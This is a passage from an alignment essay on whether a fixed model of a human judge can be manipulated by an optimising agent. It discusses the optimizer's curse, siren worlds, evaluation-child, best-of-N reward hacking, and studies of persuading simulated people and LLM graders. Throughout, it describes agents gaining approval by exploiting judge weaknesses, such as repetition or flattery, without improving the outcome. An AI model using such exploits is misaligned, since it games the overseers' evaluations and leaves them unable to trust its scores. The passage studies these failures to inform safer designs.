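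Removing the agent's influence altogether would also defeat the purpose, because a judge can tell good work from bad only by seeing something that depends on the work. This means that x must depend on a. But designers can change how many different presentations the agent can reach for the same outcome. If it can reach only one, it has to improve the outcome to improve its score, whereas if it can choose among thousands, improving the presentation will often be easier.

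### Changing one's mind during the judging

So far the presentation has been a sentence, a pair of bets or a test result, but it can also be long. Suppose the agent's proposal runs to a hundred pages, and the simulated person reads for an hour before giving a score. People who read for an hour sometimes change their minds, and a faithful model has to allow for that. By the time the simulated person gives the score, their opinions may have changed, and perhaps their preferences too.

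The fixed model was meant to exclude preference change, but the simulated person's preferences can therefore still change during the simulation. Bob scored exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 in his natural state and +100 once converted. Developers fix a model of natural Bob, so each simulation starts from the right state, and the agent proposes to show the real Bob conspiracy videos. If the proposal is one line long, the simulated Bob gives it −100. If the agent may attach supporting material and attaches the videos, the simulated Bob watches them, converts during the run and may give the proposal +100.

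"Fixed" can therefore only mean that each run begins from the same state. In a simulated person built on a language model, the network's parameters may be frozen, but its next answer also depends on the text it has processed so far, which grows throughout the run. Starting the next run from θ0 discards that text.

Resetting the model between runs is still useful. An agent judged by a living person can gradually influence them over a hundred conversations and benefit in a later one. With a reset, any influence on the model has to work within a single run, starting from scratch each time. The shorter the run, the closer the design comes to a judge whose preferences stay fixed.

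But a judge who runs for only thirty seconds cannot understand a hundred-page proposal and will rely on the summary, which is the easiest part to slant. Hibbard sets a reasonable time limit, but a reasonable limit isn't necessarily safe, since the time a person needs to understand an unfamiliar outcome may also be enough to persuade them. It isn't obvious how to separate understanding from persuasion even in principle, because a person who learns something important during the run ought to change their opinion.

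The reset also removes a protection that human judges have. Someone who approves a plan and later sees it fail may distrust the next plan presented the same way. The fixed model carries nothing over from one judgement to the next, so a presentation that worked once will keep working until the developers notice and update the model.

### How faithful is the model on persuasive inputs?

The second step is the weakest. It assumes that the model predicts the person's verdict on both persuasive and ordinary presentations, and the usual tests provide little evidence of that. Developers typically check a model against human judgements it has not seen, most of which concern ordinary cases. If one test item in a thousand were a presentation carefully built to win approval for something bad, a model that got every such item wrong would lose a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, too little for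 anyone to notice. But an agent that searches for high scores may produce almost nothing but presentations of this kind.

Success on famous examples does not show that a model is faithful either. A language model that answers the disease problem as the 1981 students did may have read about it, since psychologists have discussed it for decades. It could reproduce the students' 72% and 22% and still miss the effect of a new wording.

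An inherited weakness is an input that wrongly persuades the model because it would wrongly persuade the person. The split bets are an inherited weakness in any faithful model of the people who chose the worse pair. An added weakness is an input that wrongly persuades the model but would not persuade the person. For example, a reward model that has learned that long answers tend to get good ratings may approve a long answer that a person would find empty.

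A more accurate model adds fewer weaknesses to those it inherits from the person. A perfect model adds none, but it keeps every inherited weakness, since correcting one would make it disagree with the person. Testing the model against human verdicts cannot reveal an inherited weakness, because the model and the person agree. An agent that exploits either an added or an inherited weakness is gaming its reward function, as Everitt and colleagues use the word.

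The model might instead resist a presentation that would have fooled the person. Then the second step is false for that input, and the agent gains nothing from the presentation. This resistance would be welcome, and developers may want to produce it deliberately. But a model that differs from the person in helpful ways may also differ in harmful ways, and its developers need something other than the person's own verdict to tell the helpful differences from the harmful ones.

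Doubts about the second step are therefore not enough to show that the fixed model is safe from manipulation. If the model is unfaithful because it is gullible in new ways, the agent can still win approval for a bad outcome by different means. The conclusion fails only if the model is harder to fool than the person and has no weaknesses of its own that the agent can exploit. How present-day simulators compare with people is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for every simulator or kind of persuasion.

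### How large are the two channels?

If presentation could move verdicts only slightly, closing the preference-shift channel would solve most of the problem. An experiment on political opinion gives a rough comparison. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them then each had a single openly persuasive conversation.

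Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of opinion. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert chatbot resembles the preference-shift channel, because it works on a person slowly and away from any moment of decision. In the open conversation, someone makes a case and the person then answers, which is closer to the presentation channel. If these resemblances hold, a fixed model closes the preference-shift channel, which is the smaller of the two, but leaves the presentation channel open.

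Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to openly persuasive conversations with chatbots probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force their users into such conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that AI systems are extremely persuasive in studies but that there is no evidence of such persuasion in the wild. Neither argument is reassuring about a judge, who cannot leave the conversation or change the subject because the job is to look at what the agent presents and give a verdict. In this respect, the judge's situation is much closer to the experiment than to ordinary life.

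The studies may understate what an agent could do to a simulated judge. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including champion debaters. The paper traces the advantage to how quickly the systems supplied large amounts of information. Coached experts could tie with an AI restricted to human speed and message length. A simulated person can take in text much faster than a living one, so human reading limits protect it only if its designers build them in.

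Still, political opinions are an imperfect stand-in for judgements of outcomes, so the 1 and the 21 do not give the sizes of the two channels in general. Political views might be harder to move than a first impression of an unfamiliar plan, because people have often held them for years and tie them to their friends and their party. But a plan can have checkable facts, such as whether the bridge stands up, and those might make a judge harder to sway than on a question of economic policy. A 21-point shift on a policy question is also not a 21-point shift toward error, since reasonable people disagree about the policy.

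The 1-point figure is also a questionable measure of the preference-shift channel. The covert chatbot used only argument, and only when the subject arose. An agent with years of contact could also use flattery, habit and dependence. I would conclude from this experiment only that covert argument over eight weeks is a weak form of slow influence, not that live judges are safe from it.

Persuasion may also change opinions more easily than decisions that require people to give something up. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers while the rest decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. The deciders discussed the choice with a language model, one of the human advisers or nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. But Hackenburg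 and colleagues found AI systems nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The results may differ partly because the advisers were helping people think through a donation, while the fundraisers were asking for one. A judge who scores an agent's work usually gives up nothing by being generous, so the effects on opinion are probably the better guide to how easily a judge can be persuaded.

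## Would an agent exploit the model without meaning to deceive?

The prosecutor in the courtroom example wants convictions and designs his tests to get them. An agent can exploit a model of a person without any such purpose. It can list its options, have the model score each one and carry out the one that scores highest. If the list is long enough and some bad options score well, a bad option will eventually score highest, even if the agent never considers whether the judge is mistaken. Hibbard's acting agent works this way.

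This makes the problem harder to detect, because someone checking an agent for deception would naturally look for a plan to mislead, and there may not be one.

### Worlds that pass inspection

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2014) considered a case with a deceiver and then one without. In the first, a superintelligent AI is secretly evil. Its keepers allow it only to design future worlds, show them to human inspectors and supply a plan for bringing about whichever world they approve. It has to do all of this honestly, so it can cause harm only through its choice of worlds.

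Such an AI would offer a siren world, which looks irresistible on inspection but hides something terrible. Armstrong describes one that he thinks would work on him. At first it looks complicated and wrong, with a hint of something more. The longer he studies it, the better he seems to understand his own values, and every doubt he raises ends in a new confirmation. The world's suffering is hidden at a level of complexity that no human inspection reaches. The inspectors' tests and follow-up questions may be clever, but they are far simpler than a whole universe, so plenty can be hidden from them.

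The evil AI is unnecessary. Any siren world it could design is already one of the possible worlds, so an unlimited search for whatever the inspectors like best can find it without anyone designing it.

Armstrong concedes that siren worlds may be rare, since they need machinery to conceal the suffering as well as the suffering itself. He thinks marketing worlds are a further danger. They win the search because they are the best at seeming good, and they need not contain any hidden evil. He compares two superintelligences whose worlds an outsider will score. One leaves its happy people alone, and the other can make its puppets do anything or appear to feel anything. The second can probably score higher on whatever the outsider measures, because people in a truly happy world don't keep announcing their happiness in case someone is watching.

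More checks don't solve this by themselves. If the inspectors add a summary score and then an automated test before their own inspection, the search finds worlds that pass all three.

Some readers objected that the things people value tend to come together. A designer who asks for a fast and efficient car will get an aerodynamic one without asking, and a society with good education and little poverty probably has other virtues that nobody listed. On this view, faking a good world takes more work than making one. Armstrong replied that even if some worlds have plenty of both A and B, the world with the most A may have little B. He also thought an AI choosing between real liberty and a better appearance of liberty would choose the appearance if it was scored on appearance.

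Another reader asked why the best-looking world should be any worse than an acceptable world picked at random. If how good a world looks were unrelated to how good it is among the acceptable worlds, choosing by looks would do no harm on average. This is a good objection, and the arithmetic of selection shows when it holds.

### How a search selects for error

Suppose a judge scores several options that all have the same true worth, and each score is off by a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, so the judge isn't biased. But the option with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favour, and more options make that error larger:

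| Options scored | Expected error in the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. The row for three options is their example, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes that with 30 options, the disappointment is about twice the standard deviation of the estimates.

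The reader's objection holds in this example. All the options are equally good, so the judge loses nothing by choosing the winner, even though it turns out worse than the judge expected. Search can even help. If true worth also varies, with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 options has an expected score of about 4.6. Half of that is error and half is true worth, so the winner is about 2.3 better than an average option.

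The equal-worth case matters more when the options are different descriptions of a single plan. They all have the same true worth, so choosing the best-scoring one selects only for error. An agent that tries 1,000 wordings of a bad plan raises the plan's score by about 3.2 points without improving the plan. The bad plan would then be expected to beat a better plan described once, unless the better plan is ahead by more than those 3.2 points.

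A live person limits this kind of search. Someone who reads a proposal every ten minutes gets through 48 in an eight-hour day. A model that answers in one second gets through 86,400 in 24 hours, and developers can run many copies at once, none of which get tired. The fixed model therefore removes one way to manipulate the judge but makes the search for another much faster.

Search does the most harm when bad options have larger errors than good ones. Suppose 500 good plans have a true worth of 1 and scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, while 500 bad plans have a true worth of 0 and scores with a standard deviation of 2. If the judge compares one good plan with one bad plan, the good plan wins about 69% of the time. Over the whole set, the highest-scoring good plan gets about 2.5 and the highest-scoring bad plan about 6.1, so a bad plan almost certainly wins. Presentations plausibly follow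 this pattern, because a good plan looks good under most accurate descriptions, while a bad plan's score depends heavily on which facts the description leaves out.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general version for best-of-N selection, which generates N candidates and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. When errors are largest for the worst candidates, even bell-curve errors can make the winner worse than a random pick. If the errors have the same spread for all candidates, the result depends on how common very large errors are. With bell-curve errors, the winner's true quality keeps rising as N grows. With somewhat more large errors (a Laplace distribution), it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, it eventually falls back to that of a random pick, because an extreme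 score is then almost no evidence of quality.

If an argument made the judge give top marks to anything, that would be an error of this last type. So whether judges have such weaknesses, and how rare they are, matters more than their average accuracy. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the reward model ranked pairs correctly about 83% of the time, yet a large enough search still made the result worse.

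The results for real reward models are less alarming. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 candidate answers to each prompt. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. One reward model picked correct answers most often when choosing between two candidates, and about six percentage points less often when choosing among 32. Three others lowered correctness even when choosing between two. So the failure occurs but is uncommon at this scale, although tests with 32 candidates can't show what happens with a million.

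### A robot with no motive

An experiment on simulated robots shows the effect in a system that almost certainly has no beliefs about its judge. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had an unmodified robot control model propose between 1 and 75 movements at each step. A checker predicted what each movement would do and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the checker, for example by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects.

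In one test, the robot was only allowed movements that the checker predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with five candidate movements to 161 with 75. This happened without the robot trying to get past the checker, because a larger pool contained more unsafe movements that scored well and looked safe to the checker.

Over all 60 test cases, though, more search still helped a little. Safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% with a perfect checker. Violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% with a perfect checker. The worst results came from groups of tasks that the team picked out to show the effect. In one of them, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. The checker's errors were faults in a physics simulation, not human weaknesses, but selection works the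 same way on both.

### The child who studies his mother's approval

In 2022, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that the fault lies in giving an agent this kind of goal. They imagined a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well (value-child), or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well (evaluation-child). Evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to predict how she would rate each plan, then follows the plan with the highest predicted rating.

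The two boys behave alike until evaluation-child gets cleverer. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and his model of her scores plans slightly higher if they involve spending time near the gym, so he works a little less and goes there more. Later he finds that if he writes certain strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Finally, without having done anything to his mother, he recites an argument so persuasive that the model returns the largest number it can, and his schoolwork no longer matters.

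Here, an agent maximises the output of a fixed human model. Turner and Baker say they are not describing tampering, since the grader in their argument can be a mathematical function that exists nowhere the agent could reach. Turner estimated a roughly 95% chance that developers would fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

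In a follow-up, Turner recommended giving up on designs that motivate an agent to get high marks from a grader. He compared them to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside, because one part of the system works to fool the grader while another works to keep it from being fooled. Adding more or smarter graders doesn't change this structure.

His alternative is value-child. Turner describes him arriving at school, where his friends are talking about a video game. Value-child expects the conversation to distract him in maths, which conflicts with his wish to work hard, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He judges his plans, but he doesn't search for the one he would judge most hard-working. Evaluation-child would count a plan that fooled his own sense of hard work as a success, while value-child would see it as an accident to avoid. Turner concedes that value-child can still be fooled, especially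 by someone who sets out to fool him, but value-child has no reason to look for ways to fool himself.

The distinction concerns what the trained agent is trying to do. Turner does not object to using a grader during training, because he thinks rewards shape an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. His objection also doesn't cover a person who considers five plans for the afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun.

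### Has the conflict only moved?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that an agent optimising evaluations might trick the evaluator, but he did not accept that developers should therefore abandon the approach. He argued that in nearly all the proposals he thought had a chance of helping, people supply information about what is good, and that information affects which plans the agent chooses. Passing on that information can go wrong whether the agent aims at evaluations and fools the evaluator, or pursues values directly but has values that don't match what people wanted. The mother might end up with almost-value-child, who values challenging work for its own sake and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall.

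Shah gave a similar example about diamonds. During training, the developers might reward an agent for pictures of diamonds that they mistake for real ones, and it may learn to value the pictures. Or they might reward it for real diamonds that it made while thinking of them as pretty, transparent rocks, and it may learn to value any such rock and later fill the universe with clear quartz. The result is bad even though nobody fooled a grader after training.

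Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. A person can love their mother without loving her in exactly the right way, and small changes to that love do no great harm, but one badly overrated plan can ruin everything if the agent searches for the highest-rated plan. Shah answered that this covers only some kinds of imperfection. Slightly weakening a good value may be harmless, but a value aimed at the wrong thing, such as quartz, will direct all of the agent's planning toward it.

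Shah also thought that a grader could be good enough without being perfect, as long as it had no errors that this particular agent could find. It might see all the reasoning that produced a plan, not just the finished plan, and it might refuse any plan that makes the agent much smarter without also improving the grader.

Steven Byrnes, also an alignment researcher, suggested that Turner's real target was a simple grader that never changes and faces an enormous range of plans. He also thought that directly held values only hide the conflict, which is "just off-stage" when the programmer is left out of the picture. If Byrnes tries to make an AI want diamonds as he understands them, it will want diamonds as it understands them, and an odd way of satisfying that wish will look to him like an exploit. With a grader, the difference is between his understanding and the grader's. After they discussed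 it, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and clarified that he meant agents that mainly or only optimise the grader's output.

Turner seems right that the two kinds of agent fail differently. An agent that aims at evaluations gains from every error in them, so it has a reason to search for more. An agent with slightly wrong values has no such reason, although it may pursue the wrong thing just as hard. But this doesn't show that developers can produce value-child, and Shah's quartz example gives a reason to doubt that they can. The replies suggest a stronger judge and a narrower search as defences against an agent that does aim at the score of a fixed human model. A stronger judge is hard to combine with a faithful model, because a faithful model has to keep the person's weak points.

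### Flaws that the training process finds

An agent may also exploit a judge without trying to get a high score. Wei Dai raised this possibility in a discussion of overseers, the people or programs that evaluate an AI during training. An agent thinking about an unrelated subject might happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation and earn a high reward, and training would then strengthen that way of thinking. Even an overseer that is smarter than the agent and can read its thoughts would find no plan to attack, because the agent never thought about the overseer.

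Even if the agent does not mean to deceive, its training process searches for flaws in the model. Training tries out many variations in behaviour and keeps what scores well, whether or not anyone understands why. Just as it learns grammar, a chatbot could learn a turn of phrase that makes a simulated person more generous.

Evan Hubinger took the problem seriously but offered some reasons for hope. He expected the training process to be much less intelligent than the model it trains, and to change the model slowly. The overseer could then inspect earlier versions, find the point at which exploiting a flaw began to help the model, and retrain from just before it. Dai answered that a simple process with far more computing power than the agent might still find every flaw eventually, and that future training methods might not be slow or simple. Hubinger's proposal also needs an overseer who can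 recognise the flaw when shown it. A fixed model of the person would do this poorly, since the flaw is an input that it judges wrongly.

### Searching less

Armstrong's answer was to search less hard. Siren and marketing worlds win because they have extreme scores, but they are rare, and merely acceptable worlds should be far more common. He proposed choosing at random among the worlds that people would call pretty good. Another option is to search a limited number of worlds and take the best. A reader suggested taking the first acceptable world that comes up, which Armstrong thought was better than the limited search.

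Suppose one option in 1,000 is good, one in a million is a trick that outscores everything else, and the judge rejects the rest.

| Options searched, taking the best | Chance of finding a good option | Chance that a trick wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A search of about 10,000 options is nearly sure to find something good and seldom finds a trick. Taking the first acceptable option is safer still, since it ends in a trick only about once in 1,000 times, however many options there are, but it misses any better option further along. The best size for a limited search depends on how common good options and tricks are, which nobody would know in advance.

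Armstrong also suggested limiting the search to realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future give about 33 million possible worlds, few enough that they probably include no marketing world. He considered it crucial that none of the decisions be about switching on an AI that itself optimises for passing inspection.

All of this assumes that tricks are rare among the options, and readers found reasons to doubt it. One pointed out that an AI with nearly the right values might produce worlds that look like siren worlds, and that such AIs are probably more common than ones with exactly the right values. A random choice among acceptable-looking worlds would then often be a bad one. Another reader imagined a seemingly ordinary decision about buying shares in a small AI company. Years later the company builds a dangerous AI, which has a reason to fill its predicted world with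 messages that persuade today's inspectors to choose that world. In that story, looking at the wrong prediction even once may be enough to persuade them.

Shah made the related point that considering only two or three plans doesn't in itself make an agent safer, because the plans aren't random and safety depends on how the agent came up with them. If training has already taught an agent which presentations the model rates highly, its first plan may be a trick, and it will choose that plan if it takes the first acceptable option. Limiting the search also hurts performance. Dai noted that an agent kept from the best plans will lose out to one that isn't, which gives developers a reason to loosen the limit.

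Armstrong later softened his view. A reader asked whether the scenarios were really warnings against naive optimisation, a problem that careful modelling of what people know about their uncertainty and preferences could mostly deal with. Armstrong largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

The optimizer's curse has a standard correction of this sort, which combines each score with a prior estimate of how good such options usually are. In the earlier example, where worth and error vary equally, this means halving every score. Halving removes the disappointment but keeps the ranking, so the same option is chosen. The correction changes the choice only when it takes into account which scores are less reliable. Turner and Baker add that a very wide search will find any mistakes in the correction.

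Researchers have now tested milder limits. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for many selection methods, including best-of-N, true quality has at most one turning point as the search intensifies. Where quality rises and then falls, their algorithm finds the best place to stop. Gui and colleagues limited the number of candidates only where a separate set of answers showed a problem. In the six combinations where this happened, correctness rose by about nine percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates, though the average gain over all 65 combinations was under one point.

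Khattar and colleagues tried choosing at random among the robot's candidates, giving better-scoring ones a higher chance. For one kind of checker error, the right setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gains were smaller when the error was noise in the predicted positions, and no single setting was best for every kind of error.

The methods of Khalaf and of Gui need a sample of outputs whose true quality is known. For code, developers can get this by running the program. For an accurate model of a person, they can't get it by asking the person to judge the same presentation. They would need a different check, such as showing the person the outcome plainly beside its alternatives, or waiting to see how it turns out.

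## Do today's simulated people respond to persuasion as people do?

Today's simulated people respond to persuasion only roughly as people do. Language models recognise much of what makes an argument persuasive to people, such as detail and evidence, but they are also swayed by things that should not sway people, and they resist some things that people find persuasive.

A model of a person may have inherited weaknesses, which it shares with the person, and added ones, which are its own. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to give the model and the person the same input and know independently that approving it would be a mistake. Few studies meet both conditions. Some never test people, and others use matters of opinion, where giving in isn't clearly a mistake and a mismatch shows only that the model is inaccurate.

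### Arguments that changed someone's mind

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. Researchers can therefore see which replies persuaded the poster, by the poster's own account. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. They told eight language models to play the poster, showed each model the replies one at a time, and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

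The models' agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, kappa here equals twice the accuracy minus one, so the best model was right about 59% of the time and the worst about 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters, so they seem to share a way of judging arguments that differs from the human one.

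The models erred in different directions. GLM-4.7 mostly held on to the poster's opinion, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted almost anything. Chen and colleagues then changed the question. Instead of playing the poster, the model had to predict, as an outside observer, whether the reply would change the poster's mind. All eight models became more resistant. Their error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite work out as follows:

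| How the model was asked | Accepted replies that had changed the poster's mind | Accepted replies that had not |
|---|---|---|
| As the poster | 84% | 75% |
| As an observer | 24% | 17% |

The new question greatly changed how readily the model gave way but hardly changed its ability to tell a successful reply from a failed one. The gap between the columns is 9 points in one row and 6 in the other. A designer who builds a judge from this model could make it gullible or stubborn by rewording one instruction, but neither version would imitate the poster well. Chen and colleagues note that people tend to err the other way, since they usually think persuasive messages influence others more than themselves.

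Longer replies and replies with links to outside sources did better with both people and models. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced words and ideas that the post had not used, whereas replies that stayed close to the post did better with the models. Confident wording helped with people but made no reliable difference to the models.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the replies by whether they appealed to reason, emotion or credibility, such as the writer's experience or an expert source. Replies that relied on emotion alone changed 42% of posters' minds but only 24% of the models' verdicts on average. The models seem to lack a human weakness here, but only about 60 replies, 1% of the total, were of this kind. The evidence on credibility is firmer, because about 900 replies combined all three appeals. These persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of models. People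 respond to credibility too, so the models appear to have inherited this weakness and to show it more strongly.

The study is a hard test of the models, perhaps too hard. They were given only the post, so none of them was a model of that particular poster. The study also did not test human readers on the same replies, and a stranger might not do much better than 59%. Some replies counted as failures may have swayed the poster without earning a mark. Replies that change someone's mind on Reddit may well be right, so the 75% is not a rate of wrongful persuasion. Still, the study shows that a language model told to play a stranger poorly predicts which arguments will sway that stranger.

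### Predicting how far people move

A fixed human model can play a person or, as Hibbard's learned program would, predict them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction on 1,035 people in the United States and Britain who had asked a chatbot for everyday advice on topics such as money or loneliness. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, harmful or benign, and instructions to use manipulative tactics, while in others it had neither. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

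Four language models then predicted the second rating from the transcript and the first rating. When the models had no other information, the correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.38 to 0.46. The best model therefore accounted for about a fifth (0.46² ≈ 0.21) of the variation in how far people moved.

The models do less well when judged by the size of their errors. People moved by about 16 points on average, up or down, so predicting no change for everyone would give an average error of about 16 points. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points, and the other three models' were 15.6 to 16.6, which is no real improvement. The models did predict to some extent who would move more than whom, which the correlation measures. GPT-4o slightly underestimated how much people moved, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 slightly overestimated it.

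Shen and colleagues also gave the predictors each participant's demographic details and personality scores, but only one of the four improved noticeably. The correlation for GPT-4o fell from 0.460 to 0.453. These results may discourage anyone who hopes to build a separate model for each person.

They also tried four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Most of the scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved, and the highest correlation, for an overall rating of persuasiveness, was 0.137. So a filter that removes manipulative-sounding text before a judge sees it could leave in much of the text that changes beliefs.

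These results can't be sorted into weaknesses the models inherit from people and weaknesses they add. A wrong prediction shows that a model is unfaithful to the people it simulates. The belief statements concern questions with no agreed answer, such as whether paid mental health tools are better than free ones, so a change of mind can't be counted as an error.

### A simulated person with written-down beliefs

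Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people how strongly they agreed with a claim after every message from a persuasive chatbot. The team then grouped participants by how their agreement changed over the conversation. One group of 44 barely changed, while another of 40 changed a lot early on and then partly reverted. Because people responded so differently, a model of the average participant would be wrong about nearly all of them.

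Most researchers simulate a person by telling a language model to play one. Moore and colleagues instead built a simulator that keeps the simulated person's beliefs outside the language model. For each of 27 debating topics, they drew up a small network of linked beliefs. For example, the claim that social media are making people stupid might be linked to a belief that short videos reduce attention span. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into claims, and fixed equations raise or lower the probabilities of the beliefs those claims concern. The language model then puts the updated beliefs into words as the simulated person's reply.

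A language model then read 50 conversations of each kind and scored how human the persuaded party seemed, from 0 to 100. The simulator with explicit beliefs scored 81.3, real people 80.0 and a language model with a plain prompt 64.7. A language model given the same network in its instructions, but no equations to update it, scored 64.2, so the gain seems to come from the equations. These scores are somewhat suspect because a language model assigned them, and it is still in question whether language models see persuasion as people do.

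Moore and colleagues also compared the simulators with people's actual answers. For one topic, they matched 76 participants by their starting beliefs and measured how well each simulator predicted a person's final beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the simulator with explicit beliefs and 0.145 for the plain one. Predicting from another real person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. By this measure, the plain simulator predicts a person's final beliefs about as well as another person does, though the researchers treat the small differences as only a pilot result.

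Moore and colleagues replaced the persuasive chatbot with a program that only repeated, every turn, that the claim was true or that it was false. The plain simulator moved 7.6 points more, out of 100, in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, it started at about 3% agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5's arguments left it at 3%, while repetition took it to 92%. The simulator with explicit beliefs instead moved 6.9 points less in response to repetition than to arguments.

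This is the clearest added weakness in the literature on simulated people. Moore and colleagues did not test the repetition on participants but assumed it doesn't persuade people, which seems safe for a jump from 3 to 92. They also ranked six persuaders, including the repeating program, by how far each moved the simulated people. The program came second against the plain simulator and last against the one with explicit beliefs. Training an agent on the plain simulator's responses could therefore teach it to repeat itself instead of arguing.

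The plain simulator passed a test on ordinary arguments but failed badly on an input that no ordinary persuader would use. An agent searching for high scores would soon find that input.

### Building in human mistakes

The simulators above depart from people in ways that nobody chose. A group at Princeton tried to choose the departures. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, took equations that psychologists and economists use for biased reasoning and instructed language models to follow them. One of these, Grether's model, changes Bayes' rule by adding two exponents. In terms of odds,

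odds after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

where the strength is how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant is guilty. With α and β both at 1 this is Bayes' rule. An α below 1 describes someone who neglects how common guilt was to begin with, and a β below 1 someone who learns too little from evidence.

The courtroom from *Bayesian Persuasion* shows what such a bias does to a judge's openness to persuasion. The odds of guilt start at 3 to 7. A prosecutor who knows the judge's exponents can choose the share q of innocent defendants who will look guilty, and sets it as high as the judge will bear:

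| Judge | Convicted, out of 100 defendants | Innocent among them |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly (α = 1, β = 1) | 60 | 30 |
| Neglects how common guilt is (α = 0.5, β = 1) | 76 | 46 |
| Learns too little from evidence (α = 1, β = 0.5) | 43 | 13 |

A simulator that reproduces the judge in the second row is more faithful to that judge than one that reasons correctly, but it is also easier to exploit. A simulator that reproduces the judge in the third row is harder to exploit than one that reasons correctly, so human bias does not always help the persuader. In both cases the simulator inherits its weakness or resistance from the judge, as its designers intended.

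Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow such equations from instructions alone, while small ones could not do so consistently. Reinforcement learning cut the small models' belief error by 26.5% on settings outside their training range. That error is the distance from the equation's answer, not from a person's answer.

To compare with real decisions, they used the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. They fitted the two exponents to the verdicts of each of 446 court sessions, covering 56,623 cases. Stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better when their instructions contained the fitted equation than when they were told to play a judge. Some of that advantage may come from the fitted numbers, which already reflect how readily each court convicted.

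The models also convicted more often when the evidence against the defendant came early than when the same evidence came late, even when told to apply Bayes' rule, under which order makes no difference. Order affects people's judgments too, but no jury heard these cases in both orders, so we can't tell whether the models reproduced a human bias or added their own.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLLM*, covered a wider range, compiling 244 personality traits and mental habits from about 12,000 academic papers. They wrote 11,359 scenarios in which several of these interact and trained models on the resulting conversations. The smaller trained model beat a model four times its size without this training at showing several habits interacting as the scenario required. The tests measure whether a character displays a habit, for instance by worrying that everyone is looking at them, so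 a model may play an overconfident man very well and still not fall for the things overconfident men fall for.

### Language models as judges

Persuasion also works on language models that judge answers without playing anybody in particular, even where the subject is arithmetic.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to problems from six mathematics collections and checked them by hand. They asked 14 language models to mark each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence of persuasion. The seven kinds of persuasion included flattery, pity, and appeals to authority or to the model's consistency. The added sentence didn't change the mathematics, so any change in the mark was an error.

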